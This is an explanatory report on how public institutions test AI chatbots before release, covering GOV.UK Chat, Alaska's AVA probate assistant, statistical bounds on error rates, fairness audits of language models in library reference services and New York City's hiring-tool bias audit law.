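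The Government Digital Service (GDS) judged each new version of GOV.UK Chat on six criteria: whether its answers were faithful to the retrieved pages, relevant, factually correct, complete, consistent, and free of text that could embarrass the government. GDS explained that a change had to improve at least one criterion without making any of the others worse. This is a good rule for comparing a version with the one before it, but it does not set the level at which a version is good enough for the public. In its posts about the pilots, GDS says the findings made the team confident but gives no such level, so it is hard to say what would have stopped the launch.

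GDS's Director of Products and Services is the senior official responsible for the chatbot, and the same directorate builds it. GDS consulted lawyers, security experts and other departments, but it does not say that any of them could block its release. The staged tests were thorough, and GDS held the service back in 2023 when the results were poor. Requiring sign-off from someone outside the directorate would still strengthen the arrangement, because a later director may be less patient.

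In May 2026 the chatbot was available only in the app, and GDS planned to start testing ways to offer it on the GOV.UK website later that year. Automated checks on live conversations flag possible problems for staff to review, but GDS has not said what result would make it suspend a topic or close the service.

### The transparency record and the equality duty

British central government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about people, with narrow exemptions such as national security. The records are meant to allow public scrutiny, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* notes that the standard is only a recommendation for councils and other public bodies.

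In the template, a department states who owns the tool, which companies helped and how it procured their help. It also describes what the tool replaced, what alternatives the department considered, how many people use the tool, how staff review its output and how someone can appeal. A technical part covers the exact model version, the data, how long the department keeps the data and how it tested performance. The last part lists impact assessments and risks.

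The entry for GOV.UK Chat is unusually informative about how the system works, but much less so about results. Under performance, DSIT describes its testing methods in some detail: automated scoring by a second language model, marking by people, and red-teaming. It gives no accuracy figure there, though under risks it says that the chatbot beats industry standards. The 90% figure appeared in a blog post five months later. The record shows no updates since its publication on 7 October 2025, so it doesn't mention that the service has opened to the public. It still describes a four-week test for at most 2,000 people, after which access would end.

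A record of this kind is a disclosure and can't block a launch. GDS's first pilot with thousands of users began eleven months before the record appeared.

The public sector equality duty goes further because a court can enforce it. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. It covers age, disability, race, sex and several other characteristics. The leading case on software is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 2020. The police had tried out live facial recognition without checking for themselves whether it made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities. The court held that the force had breached the duty by failing to find out, though it did not find that the software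 was biased. The manufacturer's wish to keep its training data secret did not excuse this failure, because a public body can't delegate the duty.

That reasoning also applies well to a model served by a provider. GDS can't inspect the data behind Claude, but it can send the chatbot the same question in fluent English and in the English of a recent learner, and compare the answers. It is unclear whether GDS has done this. The record lists three assessments, all from September 2025, covering data protection and security. None concerns equality, and the field for the representativeness of the data reads "N/A". The law does not prescribe how to show due regard, so GDS may have assessed equality and documented it elsewhere. Its published pilot results give accuracy across topics, with no breakdown by age, disability or first language.

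The same duty raises a question about access. When GDS announced the launch, a reader asked what it offered people without a smartphone. GDS replied that the website's information remains available on any device and that it planned to explore a web version. That is a fair answer for a new feature, but it would be less adequate if departments began to close phone lines because of the chatbot, since older and disabled people may be less likely to use the app.

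### Alaska's three-month project

The Alaska Court System already ran a free telephone helpline for family law, staffed by court employees. Its administrative director, Stacey Marz, wanted a cheap equivalent for probate. The National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that supports American courts, provided a grant, and a company called LawDroid built the Alaska Virtual Assistant, or AVA. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) reports that the project was planned to take three months but took well over a year and three months. In February 2025, *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) described AVA as in its final testing phase. It opened eleven months later.

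The model was cheap, at about 11 cents for 20 questions in one set-up, but the court lacked staff time. Its team consisted of the court administrator, the chief technology officer, a webmaster and two or three staff lawyers. Runyon reported in a follow-up article that a first project of this kind commonly takes about 30% of each person's time. For five or six people, that amounts to between one and a half and two full-time posts, on top of their existing jobs.

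The team turned official guidance into pairs of questions and answers for AVA to draw on, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*. AVA was supposed to use only these pairs, but with every model the team tried, it sometimes used other information. When a tester asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, which doesn't exist. Testers also found wrong legal inferences and inconsistent answers. A smaller problem was that AVA kept offering condolences, and the team removed most of them after people in the user tests said they were tired of hearing them.

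The team wrote 91 questions to check AVA's accuracy. Staff put each one to AVA, recorded the reply and judged whether it was right and clear, and LawDroid then adjusted the system, according to Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader's Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026). Someone who knew probate law had to read all 91 answers in every round, which proved too slow, so the team cut the list to 16. These included some questions that AVA had got wrong, some complicated ones, and some basic ones that the team expected people to ask often.

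Both lists are public. The longer one, in Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026), has 89 entries as posted, including several repeats. It is still a good list, because the questions sound like they come from Alaskans with real problems. One is about leasing a dead parent's fishing permit, and another is about relatives taking things from a house in a distant village. A few, including "Can you represent me?" and "My husband hits me," fall outside probate.

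Court Leader's short list of 16 questions keeps one about shares in Native corporations but drops fishing permits and everything outside probate. That makes sense for a quick check of the core service. But AVA's developers expect to change its model as providers retire old ones, and a new model could mishandle a message about domestic violence while still answering all 16 questions correctly.

Marz once said that AVA needed to be "100% accurate". She normally prefers to release a basic version and improve it later, but she thought AVA should meet a higher standard because a wrong answer could harm a family that acted on it. By January 2026 she had lowered that goal, and the court no longer expected AVA to do what its human helpers do, because some answers were still inaccurate or incomplete. NBC News did not report a score for AVA on the 16 questions or a minimum score required for release.

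Lowering the aim was reasonable, provided that the service also became narrower, which it did to some extent. AVA explains procedures, points to forms and links to the court's pages. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* says that the assistant covers only probate in Alaska and does not tell people what to do in their own case. Users must agree to its terms first, and the court tells them to check each answer. But a narrower service still needs a pass mark, because wrong answers about procedure can also cause harm. For example, an executor who asks "Which creditors do I pay first?" and gets the order wrong may have to cover the shortfall personally.

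AVA opened in January 2026, and the court was still offering it in May. The court keeps transcripts and has said it may ask outside organisations to audit the answers and publish a report. The court's own pages include no figures for use or accuracy, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the extra year produced a reliable service.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose that AVA had answered all 16 questions correctly. How bad could it still be?

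Let p be AVA's true error rate, the share of all real questions it would get wrong. If the test questions are a random sample of real ones, the chance that AVA answers n of them in a row correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 10%, AVA would pass a 16-question test without a mistake 18.5% of the time (0.9¹⁶), so a perfect score doesn't rule out an error rate that high.

The usual way to express this is a 95% upper bound. It is the error rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time, and any higher rate would make the result more surprising still. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

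p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Test questions, all answered correctly | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Shortcut (3/n) | Wrong answers per 1,000 users at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 19% | 171 |
| 91 | 3.2% | 3.3% | 32 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3 |

Cutting the test from 91 questions to 16 therefore made an error-free result about five times weaker as evidence. An institution can also use the formula to work out how many questions it needs. No finite number can show that a chatbot is 100% accurate, but 59 questions without an error show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of answers are wrong, and 299 show that fewer than 1% are.

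All of this depends on the test questions resembling the real ones, and in practice that assumption is wrong more often than the arithmetic is. Suppose 80% of the public's questions are of the kinds on the test list, and AVA answers them all correctly. The other 20% are about things nobody thought to include, and AVA gets half of those wrong. Its true error rate is 10%, but a test built from the list will find no errors, whether it has 16 questions or 1,000.

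Alaska's procedure had a second weakness. The 16 questions came from the same set of 91 on which LawDroid had improved AVA's answers, so AVA may have done better on them than it would on new questions. On the other hand, the team deliberately included some hard questions, which made the short list more difficult than ordinary use. Neither effect can be measured from the score, so the 17% bound should be read as what 16 new, typical questions would have supported.

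GDS avoided the worst of this by using questions people had actually asked. In the app study, it reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from users. It also has a rule against fixing the chatbot's answers to particular questions one by one, because it has so many pages to cover that improvements have to work generally. If the 90% accuracy figure comes from that review, its margin of error is only about 1.6 percentage points. For a single topic with 50 questions, the margin would be about eight points, so the overall figure is little guide to how the chatbot handles, say, carers' benefits.

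By the same formula, no successes in 508 jailbreak attempts gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the success rate. But GDS could count only the attempts it detected among people in the website and app pilots, so the bound does not extend to a determined attacker who learns from each failure.

The best argument for releasing a service in stages is that an institution can't get a representative sample of the public's questions until members of the public use the service, but it should not expose everyone to the service until it has tested it on such a sample. A small pilot gets around this problem. As in a medical trial, some people are still exposed to the risks, but there are only a few hundred or a few thousand of them, and they know that they are taking part in a test.

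### The cost of waiting

One objection to testing in stages is that it keeps a useful service from people who need it. Some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and internal research suggested that the chatbot could answer up to half of routine enquiries, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026). If that is roughly right, each month of testing leaves many people on hold whom the chatbot could have helped. In Alaska, someone in a village far from Anchorage whose mother has just died may have no lawyer nearby.

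The call-centre estimate depends on people using the chatbot instead of phoning. In the first seven weeks, without any publicity, they asked it about 300 questions a day. A more useful comparison is between the version GDS could have released and the one it did. At the earliest benchmark, 24 answers in 100 fell short of the standard, against 10 by March 2026. That is 14,000 fewer substandard answers in every 100,000. Some of the improvement came from better models, which GDS would have got by waiting even if it had tested nothing, but without testing it would not have known they were better.

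The pilots took up roughly three of the 32 months between the prototype and the unpublicised release. The two phases with outside users in 2023 lasted about a month together, GDS planned four weeks for the business pilot, and the app pilot took four. The rest of the time went on rebuilding, analysis and other sources of delay in a government project. An institution that wants to move faster should try to shorten those first.

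The objection has more force in Alaska's case, because there marking the answers was the bottleneck. The court saved time by asking fewer questions, which weakened the evidence. It might instead have paid for more markers. The Icelandic reviewers described earlier cost about €10 per evaluation, so a round of 91 questions would cost about €910. Probate lawyers charge far more than social science students, but even at ten times the price, a few rounds would cost less than months of staff time.

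Small services could also take a middle course. People's Law School in British Columbia opened its legal chatbot, Beagle+, in early 2024. The school reports 99% accuracy after repeated testing, and it uses a dashboard to track live answers and flag likely errors for review. A court that expects only a few dozen questions a day could open its chatbot to a limited number of users and have a lawyer read every conversation the next morning. The first person to get a wrong answer about creditors could then hear from the court within a day, before paying anyone. The court would need a way for users to leave contact details, which AVA currently tells them not to share.

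The objection is also right that a pilot with no pass mark has no natural end. If Marz's team had written down in advance that AVA would open once it answered 59 new questions without a serious error, the staff would have known when to stop adding features and, if the errors kept coming, when to give up.

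## A fairness audit for library reference services

The published accuracy figures for GOV.UK Chat don't compare one group of users with another. Haining Wang of Indiana University and his colleagues developed an audit to detect unequal treatment between groups in library reference services, where librarians answer questions from the public, often by email. A language model could answer these emails overnight, or during exams when librarians have more requests than they can handle. But libraries promise equal service to everyone, and a model may have learned biases from its training text.

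The audit, called the Fairness Evaluation Protocol, tests whether a model answers men and women alike. If it does, nobody should be able to tell from an answer whether it went to a man or a woman. The researchers generate thousands of answers and train classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, to guess each recipient's group. If the guesses beat chance, the answers differ systematically.

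*Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on questions to university libraries. A February 2026 chapter by Wang, Clark and Peña, now titled *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, tested three small models and covered public libraries as well as university ones.

### How the audit works

The researchers first write emails from invented library patrons. Each email contains one of three standard questions, a name, and the patron's role, such as undergraduate or outside user. University patrons ask for material on a special collection, the origin of a sports team's name, or a city's population in 1963 and 1993. Public library patrons ask how to sign and return a form by email, upload a CV, or recover a lost password. The researchers use a system prompt to instruct the model to act as a "helpful,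 respectful, and honest librarian" at a named library, and the model writes a single reply.

Only the name signals the patron's sex and ethnicity. A program cycles through twelve groups, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic categories. It draws a first name from US records of baby names and a surname from the 2010 census, which lists the ethnic make-up of each surname. For example, 95.2% of people with the surname Wang are Asian and 2.6% are White. The program chooses the question and the role at random, whatever the name, so a consistent difference between answers to men and women must come from the names.

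The next step turns each answer into numbers. In the 2026 version, the software removes very common words such as "the", along with titles such as "Mr." and "Ms.", which would reveal the patron's sex. It then keeps the 50 most frequent remaining words. Each word gets a weight, called TF-IDF, that rises with how often the word appears in the answer and falls with the number of answers that contain it.

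The researchers then train three classifiers to predict the patron's group from these weights. Logistic regression gives each word a score and adds the scores. A multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network, can also learn combinations, such as a word that matters only when another is missing. XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers use all three because one may detect a pattern that another misses.

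A classifier can memorise the answers it is trained on, so the researchers have to test it on new ones. They generate 500 answers in each of five runs, and each run has its own seed, a number that fixes the random choices. They train a classifier on four runs, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until every run has served as the test. They then compare the average accuracy with chance, which is 50% for sex and 16.7% for six ethnic groups.

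A statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the answers did not differ. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. But the 2026 study uses three models and three classifiers, which means nine tests for each attribute in each setting. If the tests were independent, a threshold of 0.05 would give at least one false alarm 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹). The researchers therefore divide the threshold by nine (0.05/9 = 0.0056), which brings that chance back to about 5%.

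If any classifier passes, the researchers use a second stage to find the words responsible. They fit a new logistic regression to all 2,500 answers and flag a word if its p-value is below 0.001 (0.05 divided by 50 words) and one unit of its weight at least doubles or halves the odds that the patron is a man. People then have to judge whether the flagged words reflect prejudice or a sensible adjustment.

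The audit needs only the model's answers, so an institution can run it on a provider-served model, and the researchers have published their code.

### Six models in university libraries

The 2025 study covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small models that anyone can download: Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, Google's Gemma-2 9B and Mistral's Ministral 8B. Llama-3.1 was the only model whose answers could be used to predict the patron's sex, and only logistic regression could do so, with 55% accuracy.

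The study also reports one significant result for ethnicity, again for Llama-3.1, where logistic regression scored 18.6% against 16.7% by chance. No single word explained it. This result is doubtful even by the study's own rules, because the published margin of error implies a p-value of at least 0.006, above the stated threshold of 0.0028. That threshold was itself lenient, because the researchers counted 36 comparisons but divided 0.05 by only 18.

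Patrons' roles made a much larger difference. Classifiers identified the role better than chance for all six models, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet they picked the right role out of six up to 54.4% of the time. This is partly because the email states the role outright, while a name only hints at sex or ethnicity. The result also shows that the classifiers can detect a large difference when there is one.

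The models used the word "research" more often in answers to professors, graduate students and outside users than to undergraduates. On average, they used "dear" less with staff and outside users. Wang and colleagues mostly interpret these patterns as professional courtesy, though they accept that people outside the university might feel less welcome. The models also used the word "access" less with outside users. That could be correct, because licences often stop a library from sending journal articles to outsiders, but it could also mean that the answers leave out a reading room open to everyone. A librarian would have to read the answers to find out.

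### Three small models in two settings

In 2026, Wang and colleagues analysed 2,500 answers per model and setting. The table gives the best classifier's accuracy in percentage points above chance.

| Setting and attribute | Llama-3.1 | Ministral | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, sex | 5.76 (significant) | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| University, ethnicity | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Public library, sex | 1.20 | 1.56 | 0.44 |
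| Public library, ethnicity | 0.49 | 3.09 | 0.69 |

None of the 18 tests for ethnicity was significant. For sex, two of the three classifiers beat chance on Llama-3.1's university answers, by 3.64 and 5.76 points. The second stage flagged one word, "dear", which Llama-3.1 used with the patron's name to open 66.1% of answers to women and 48.4% of answers to men.

The university half of this study probably doesn't independently confirm the earlier one. The average answer lengths for the three small models are identical in both, down to the margins of error, so the researchers seem to have analysed the same answers again with a shorter word list. With the shorter list, logistic regression's margin for ethnicity on Llama-3.1 fell from 1.93 points to 0.53, and XGBoost's margin for sex rose from 2.32 to 5.76. An institution that plans to act on such an audit should therefore fix the word list,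 as well as the threshold, before it sees any results.

All three models date from 2024. A library that still runs one of them unchanged on its own machines can use these results, but they are a poor guide to the models that providers offer in December 2026.

### How small a difference the audit can detect

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that a model treats everyone alike. With 500 answers in each run, a classifier that guesses at random will often score a couple of points above or below 50%. The average of five runs is still uncertain by about one point, and a test based on only five scores needs strong evidence to reach significance. As a rough guide, a classifier needs to beat chance by about 5.4 points for sex, or 4 points for ethnicity, to pass the 0.0056 threshold. Llama-3.1's margin of 3.64 points passed only because the five scores happened to be close together.

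A rule that guesses "woman" whenever an answer contains the greeting "Dear" and "man" otherwise would be right for 66.1% of women and 51.6% of men, or 58.9% overall. That is more accurate than any of the three classifiers, and its 8.9-point margin over chance is half the gap in how often the two groups got the greeting. By the same arithmetic, the audit would usually miss a gap of less than about 11 points in the use of a single word.

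Ministral's public library answers are worth re-examining for this reason. XGBoost guessed the ethnic group correctly for about 494 of 2,500 patrons, when chance would give 417. If the guesses were independent, chance would produce a surplus that large less than once in 10,000 tries. But the five rounds share training data, so the guesses are not fully independent and this figure exaggerates the evidence. A better check would be to repeat the whole procedure a few thousand times, with the patrons' labels shuffled each time, and count how often the shuffled labels do as well. Until someone does that, the lack of a significant result for Ministral is weak reassurance.

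The names may also carry too little information about ethnicity. The program picks first names by sex alone, so only the surname signals an ethnic group, and many surnames of Black and Native American patrons are just as common among White Americans. A model can't discriminate by ethnicity if the name doesn't indicate it. The researchers could measure this by having a classifier guess the group from the name. If it did little better than chance for some groups, a clean result for those groups would be weak evidence that the model treats them fairly.

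### What to do about "Dear"

The statistical evidence for a difference in greetings is strong, but the difference seems unlikely to stop anyone from finding a book or recovering a password. What should a library do about it?

A fairness audit should first establish how large a difference is. In a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, women got the greeting "Dear" 66.1% of the time and men 48.4%, so the odds of getting it were about twice as high for women (1.95 versus 0.94). The researchers also wrote that the presence of "dear" made a female recipient roughly 2,700 times more likely, but that figure applies to a full unit of the word's weight, and a single "Dear" adds only a small fraction of a unit. A library director who saw only the larger number might cancel the service because of a difference in greetings.

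It is less clear whom the difference harms. The 2025 study calls it minor evidence of bias against women, perhaps because the model may be reproducing old conventions for addressing them. But a man could equally complain that his reply was less courteous. Wang and colleagues call the pattern mild but warn that even mild biases can reinforce stereotypes when a model repeats them at scale.

The library doesn't need to settle this, because the problem is easy to fix. Its software can add the same greeting to every reply and tell the model to write only the body. This is more reliable than telling the model to greet everyone alike, since models don't always follow their prompts. The library should then run the audit again without the greetings. If the classifiers still beat chance, the replies differed in more than their greetings.

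A difference like this shouldn't delay a launch, but the library should decide before the audit which differences would. It could write down that differences in correct answers, refusals or referrals to a librarian will prevent the launch, and that differences in style require a correction and a note in the published results. It should also set a minimum size for each kind of difference, because statistical significance depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the gap. With 250,000 answers, even a one-point gap in greetings would be highly significant in a direct comparison.

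In 2025, Wang and colleagues urged libraries to adopt the protocol as a prerequisite for deployment. It provides evidence and a statistical threshold, but each library would have to specify which differences matter and give someone the authority to refuse to open the service.

### Equal words and unequal answers

Statistical parity is group fairness applied to a system's outputs. Wang and colleagues describe parity in word choice as a first screen that a fair service must pass, and they are right that passing it doesn't prove a service fair. The audit would have cleared a chatbot that told all New York employers they could keep their workers' tips, because everyone would have received the same false answer. It could also miss an error that affects only one group. If the model gave men a city's correct 1963 population and gave women the wrong figure in an otherwise identical sentence, the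 50 most frequent words would probably not differ.

But a service can be fair without passing the screen. A patron who says she is blind, for example, should not get the same advice to "take a clear photo" of a form as everyone else. The classifiers are therefore better used to flag answers for librarians to read.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI took a different approach and tried to measure the quality of answers. First-person fairness means fairness towards the person using the chatbot, whereas most earlier work on algorithms concerned people whom a system judges, such as loan applicants. The team took about 1.1 million opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers under different names. GPT-4o then graded the answers on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and politeness. The team found no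 significant difference by gender or race in the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers.

The researchers also used GPT-4o to check pairs of answers to the same message for harmful stereotypes. Chatbots' answers vary at random, so some pairs look stereotypical by chance. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the share of pairs in which the stereotype was reversed. On a random sample of English messages, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. It was higher for open-ended tasks, and above 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories.

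An audit that uses a handful of fixed wordings can easily miss a bias that appears only in a slightly different sentence. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asked ChatGPT for "5 simple projects for ece", and the user's name affected how often ChatGPT took "ece" to mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. When the researchers replaced "5" with "some", the difference between the names disappeared.

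The OpenAI study has far more varied questions than the library studies, but it relies on one OpenAI model to rate another. Human raters agreed closely with GPT-4o about gender stereotypes, with a correlation of 0.86, but agreed less about race, with a correlation of 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names. A public institution can avoid much of this problem because staff can look up the answers to many of the questions it receives. It can then mark the replies against an answer key and compare the scores between groups.

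### Dialect, language and overlapping groups

Many public chatbots are not given the user's name, so an audit of names tests a signal they rarely receive. Their input always includes the user's writing style, but both library studies used only formal, standard English.

Dialect probably matters. According to Wang and colleagues, Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that language models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments. The same models made positive statements about African Americans when the text named the group. An audit that signals ethnicity through names could therefore miss bias triggered by dialect. But these experiments measured what models infer about speakers and did not test whether speakers of African American English get worse help with a library form.

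A 2024 study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues comes closer to that. According to Eloundou and colleagues, it found that GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users with weaker English or less education. The researchers described each user in a short profile and attached a multiple-choice question, so the questions themselves were not in learners' English. New York's auditors did vary the wording of their questions to MyCity, but tried only a few examples.

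A library could run a proper test of this kind with modest effort. It would take 300 questions with known answers and ask people who speak the dialect, or who are still learning English, to rewrite each one without changing the facts. Librarians would then mark the model's answers to both versions without seeing which version each answer came from. Only pairs with one right answer and one wrong answer show a difference between the versions, so the test would compare those. If the model got only the standard version right in 30 pairs and only the rewritten version right in 10, its accuracy would be 6.7 percentage points lower on the rewritten questions (20/300). If the wording made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time.

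The same design would work for disability, with questions written by people with dyslexia or learning disabilities. Patrons who use screen readers need a different check, because their questions may look like anyone else's even if the answers are hard for them to use. In that check, they would try to complete the task with the answer they received.

The library studies also test sex and ethnicity separately, which can hide differences between groups defined by both. A model could answer White women and Black men warmly, and White men and Black women coldly. The averages would be the same for both sexes and both ethnic groups, so the model would pass both tests. Eloundou and colleagues compared some of these combined groups and found harmful gender stereotypes most often for White-sounding names and least often for Asian-sounding ones.

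Wang and colleagues say their sample is too small for such comparisons because 2,500 answers provide only about 208 for each of the twelve groups. That justifies caution with the existing data, but a small model can write another 10,000 answers without taking up any librarian's time.

### Audits of human librarians

Researchers were auditing librarians by email long before they audited models. They send the same questions under different names and compare the replies.

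| Audit | Emails | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Shachaf and Horowitz, 2006 | 138 | Worse service for African American and Arab names |
| Shachaf, Oltmann and Horowitz, 2008 | 676 | No significant differences |
| Hamer, 2021 | 144 | Worst service for a Black African name, best for a Chinese name |
| Vladoiu, Fichman and Liu, 2023 | 1,960 | Mostly equal service |

The two small audits reported bias, while the two large ones found little or none. For *Are virtual reference services color blind?*, Shachaf and Horowitz (2006) wrote to 23 research libraries as six invented people, including Latoya Johnson, Ahmed Ibrahim, Mary Anderson and Moshe Cohen. They concluded that librarians gave African Americans and Arabs lower-quality service. But their conference paper on the same emails, *Beneath the Wires* (2006), found a significant difference only in response time. Ahmed waited 3.6 days on average,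 against 0.4 for Moshe, but some replies to Ahmed took 31 days, which raised his average considerably. Latoya's and Mary's emails went out at a weekend, so their waiting times can't fairly be compared with the others'.

*Virtual Racism Rears its Head* (Furlan, 2007), a review of the journal article, pointed to the small sample and noted that the article does not report whether the people who coded the replies knew which name each reply was sent to. *Service Equality in Virtual Reference* (Shachaf, Oltmann and Horowitz, 2008) analysed almost five times as many questions and found no significant differences in speed, reliability or courtesy.

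Hamer's English study has a similar problem. Goldstein (2022), in *Uneven Adherence to Professional Guidelines and Potential Ethnic Bias in Service Provision*, reports that Hamer emailed 24 university libraries under six names. Ebunoluwa Nweke was the least likely to get a reply or an answer, and Zhao Jinghua got the best service overall, though librarians often got her name wrong. Goldstein objects that 158 replies across six names are too few to separate bias from ordinary variation between librarians. He calls the claim of ethnic bias premature, which seems right, though a sample that small can't rule out bias either.

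*Gender and racial bias in email reference services* (Vladoiu, Fichman and Liu, 2023), the largest audit, covered 505 American libraries and found broadly equal service. Librarians sometimes favoured the White woman, and in university libraries they sometimes favoured the Black man too. Separate tests for sex and ethnicity can miss patterns close to this one.

Wang and colleagues sharply contrasted their 2025 results with the disparities among human librarians. They overstated those disparities, partly because they attributed Hamer's finding to Vladoiu and colleagues, whose own results were mostly reassuring. In the 2026 version, they correct this and say that the two kinds of audit measure different things.

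Models should not be ranked against librarians on this evidence, mainly because the audits measured different things. The audits of librarians scored speed, courtesy and whether a reply dealt with the question, while the audits of models tested whether word frequencies reveal the patron's group. A model replies to everyone within seconds, so it can't show a difference in response time, the only difference that was significant in 2006. Shachaf and Horowitz also had only 23 emails for each name, while the audits of models had about 1,250 answers for each sex from a single model, enough to detect differences too small for the earlier audit to find.

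Greetings are one of the few features that both kinds of audit recorded, but comparing the results directly would be misleading. The 2005 audit of librarians compared ethnic and religious groups and counted any greeting, while the audit of Llama-3.1 compared women and men and counted only "Dear". In 2005, between 13 and 16 of the 23 emails sent under each name got a greeting, so the largest gap between any two names was 13 percentage points. With so few emails, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Llama-3.1's gap between women and men was almost 18 points, but this doesn't show that the model is less even-handed than the librarians.

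For a fair comparison, a library would have to send the same emails to its librarians and to the model. Markers would score every reply for correctness, completeness and courtesy without knowing whether a librarian or the model wrote it, or which patron it was for. The library would record response times separately. If the model is more even-handed than the staff but less accurate, patrons in every group could still be better off writing to a librarian.

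## Mandatory bias audits and how long their results stay valid

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a bias audit before they use software to screen job candidates. The law does not cover public chatbots, and no library has to run such an audit before it lets a model answer the public's emails. It is still useful here as the best-documented audit mandate. Researchers have checked how employers responded to it, and state auditors have checked how the city enforced it.

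The law lets an employer rely on an audit for a year. Facchini tested several language models repeatedly over 13 months. The results suggest a year is too long for a model served by a provider, because the provider may change or withdraw it in the meantime. Public institutions that use such models have the same problem.

### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) forbids an employer from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit in the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. Its guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), adds that the employer must notify candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor can't work for the employer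 or the software vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The employer is responsible if there is no valid audit, even when a vendor built the tool.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each group. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires a selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic category that employers report to the federal government. The auditor then compares the rates with an impact ratio:

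impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

In an example from *The Rules of the City of New York*, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination.

The auditor must also compare groups defined by both sex and ethnicity. In the same example, the tool selects 215 of 412 White men (52.2%) and 7 of 17 Native American women (41.2%), a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more of those women, the ratio would have been 0.90. A ratio based on so few people is almost meaningless, and the rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so they may never check the smallest groups. Auditors can avoid this problem by inventing users,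 as in the library audit, because they can then generate as many cases as they need.

Local Law 144 has most of the elements of a prerequisite, but it sets no passing score. DCWP tells employers that the law does not require any specific action in response to the audit results. In another of the city's worked examples, a tool that scores candidates for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaching the law, although other anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

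A public institution could calculate an impact ratio for correct answers, but a ratio above the 0.8 threshold can hide a large difference in error rates. If a chatbot answers 95% of one group's questions correctly and 80% of another's, the ratio is 0.84, even though the second group gets wrong answers four times as often (20% against 5%). When most answers are correct, comparing error rates is more informative.

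### What employers and the city did

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023 they checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

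The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have sent their notices by email. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether it needs one. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call it "null compliance" when an outsider can't tell a breach from an exemption.

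The published results also look too good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search. Employers have some reason to withhold poor results, since a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day may worry them less than giving evidence to a potential plaintiff.

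More reports appeared later, but not many. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they knew of by early November 2024, a total of 44 reports.

New York's State Comptroller reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but few reached it. When the auditors called the city's 311 line to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls were misdirected, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both accounts come from firms that sell advice or audits to employers and so have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent, but they agree on the main findings.

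DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the bias auditor's independence, the data and how the company posted its results. DCWP had not used its own review workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

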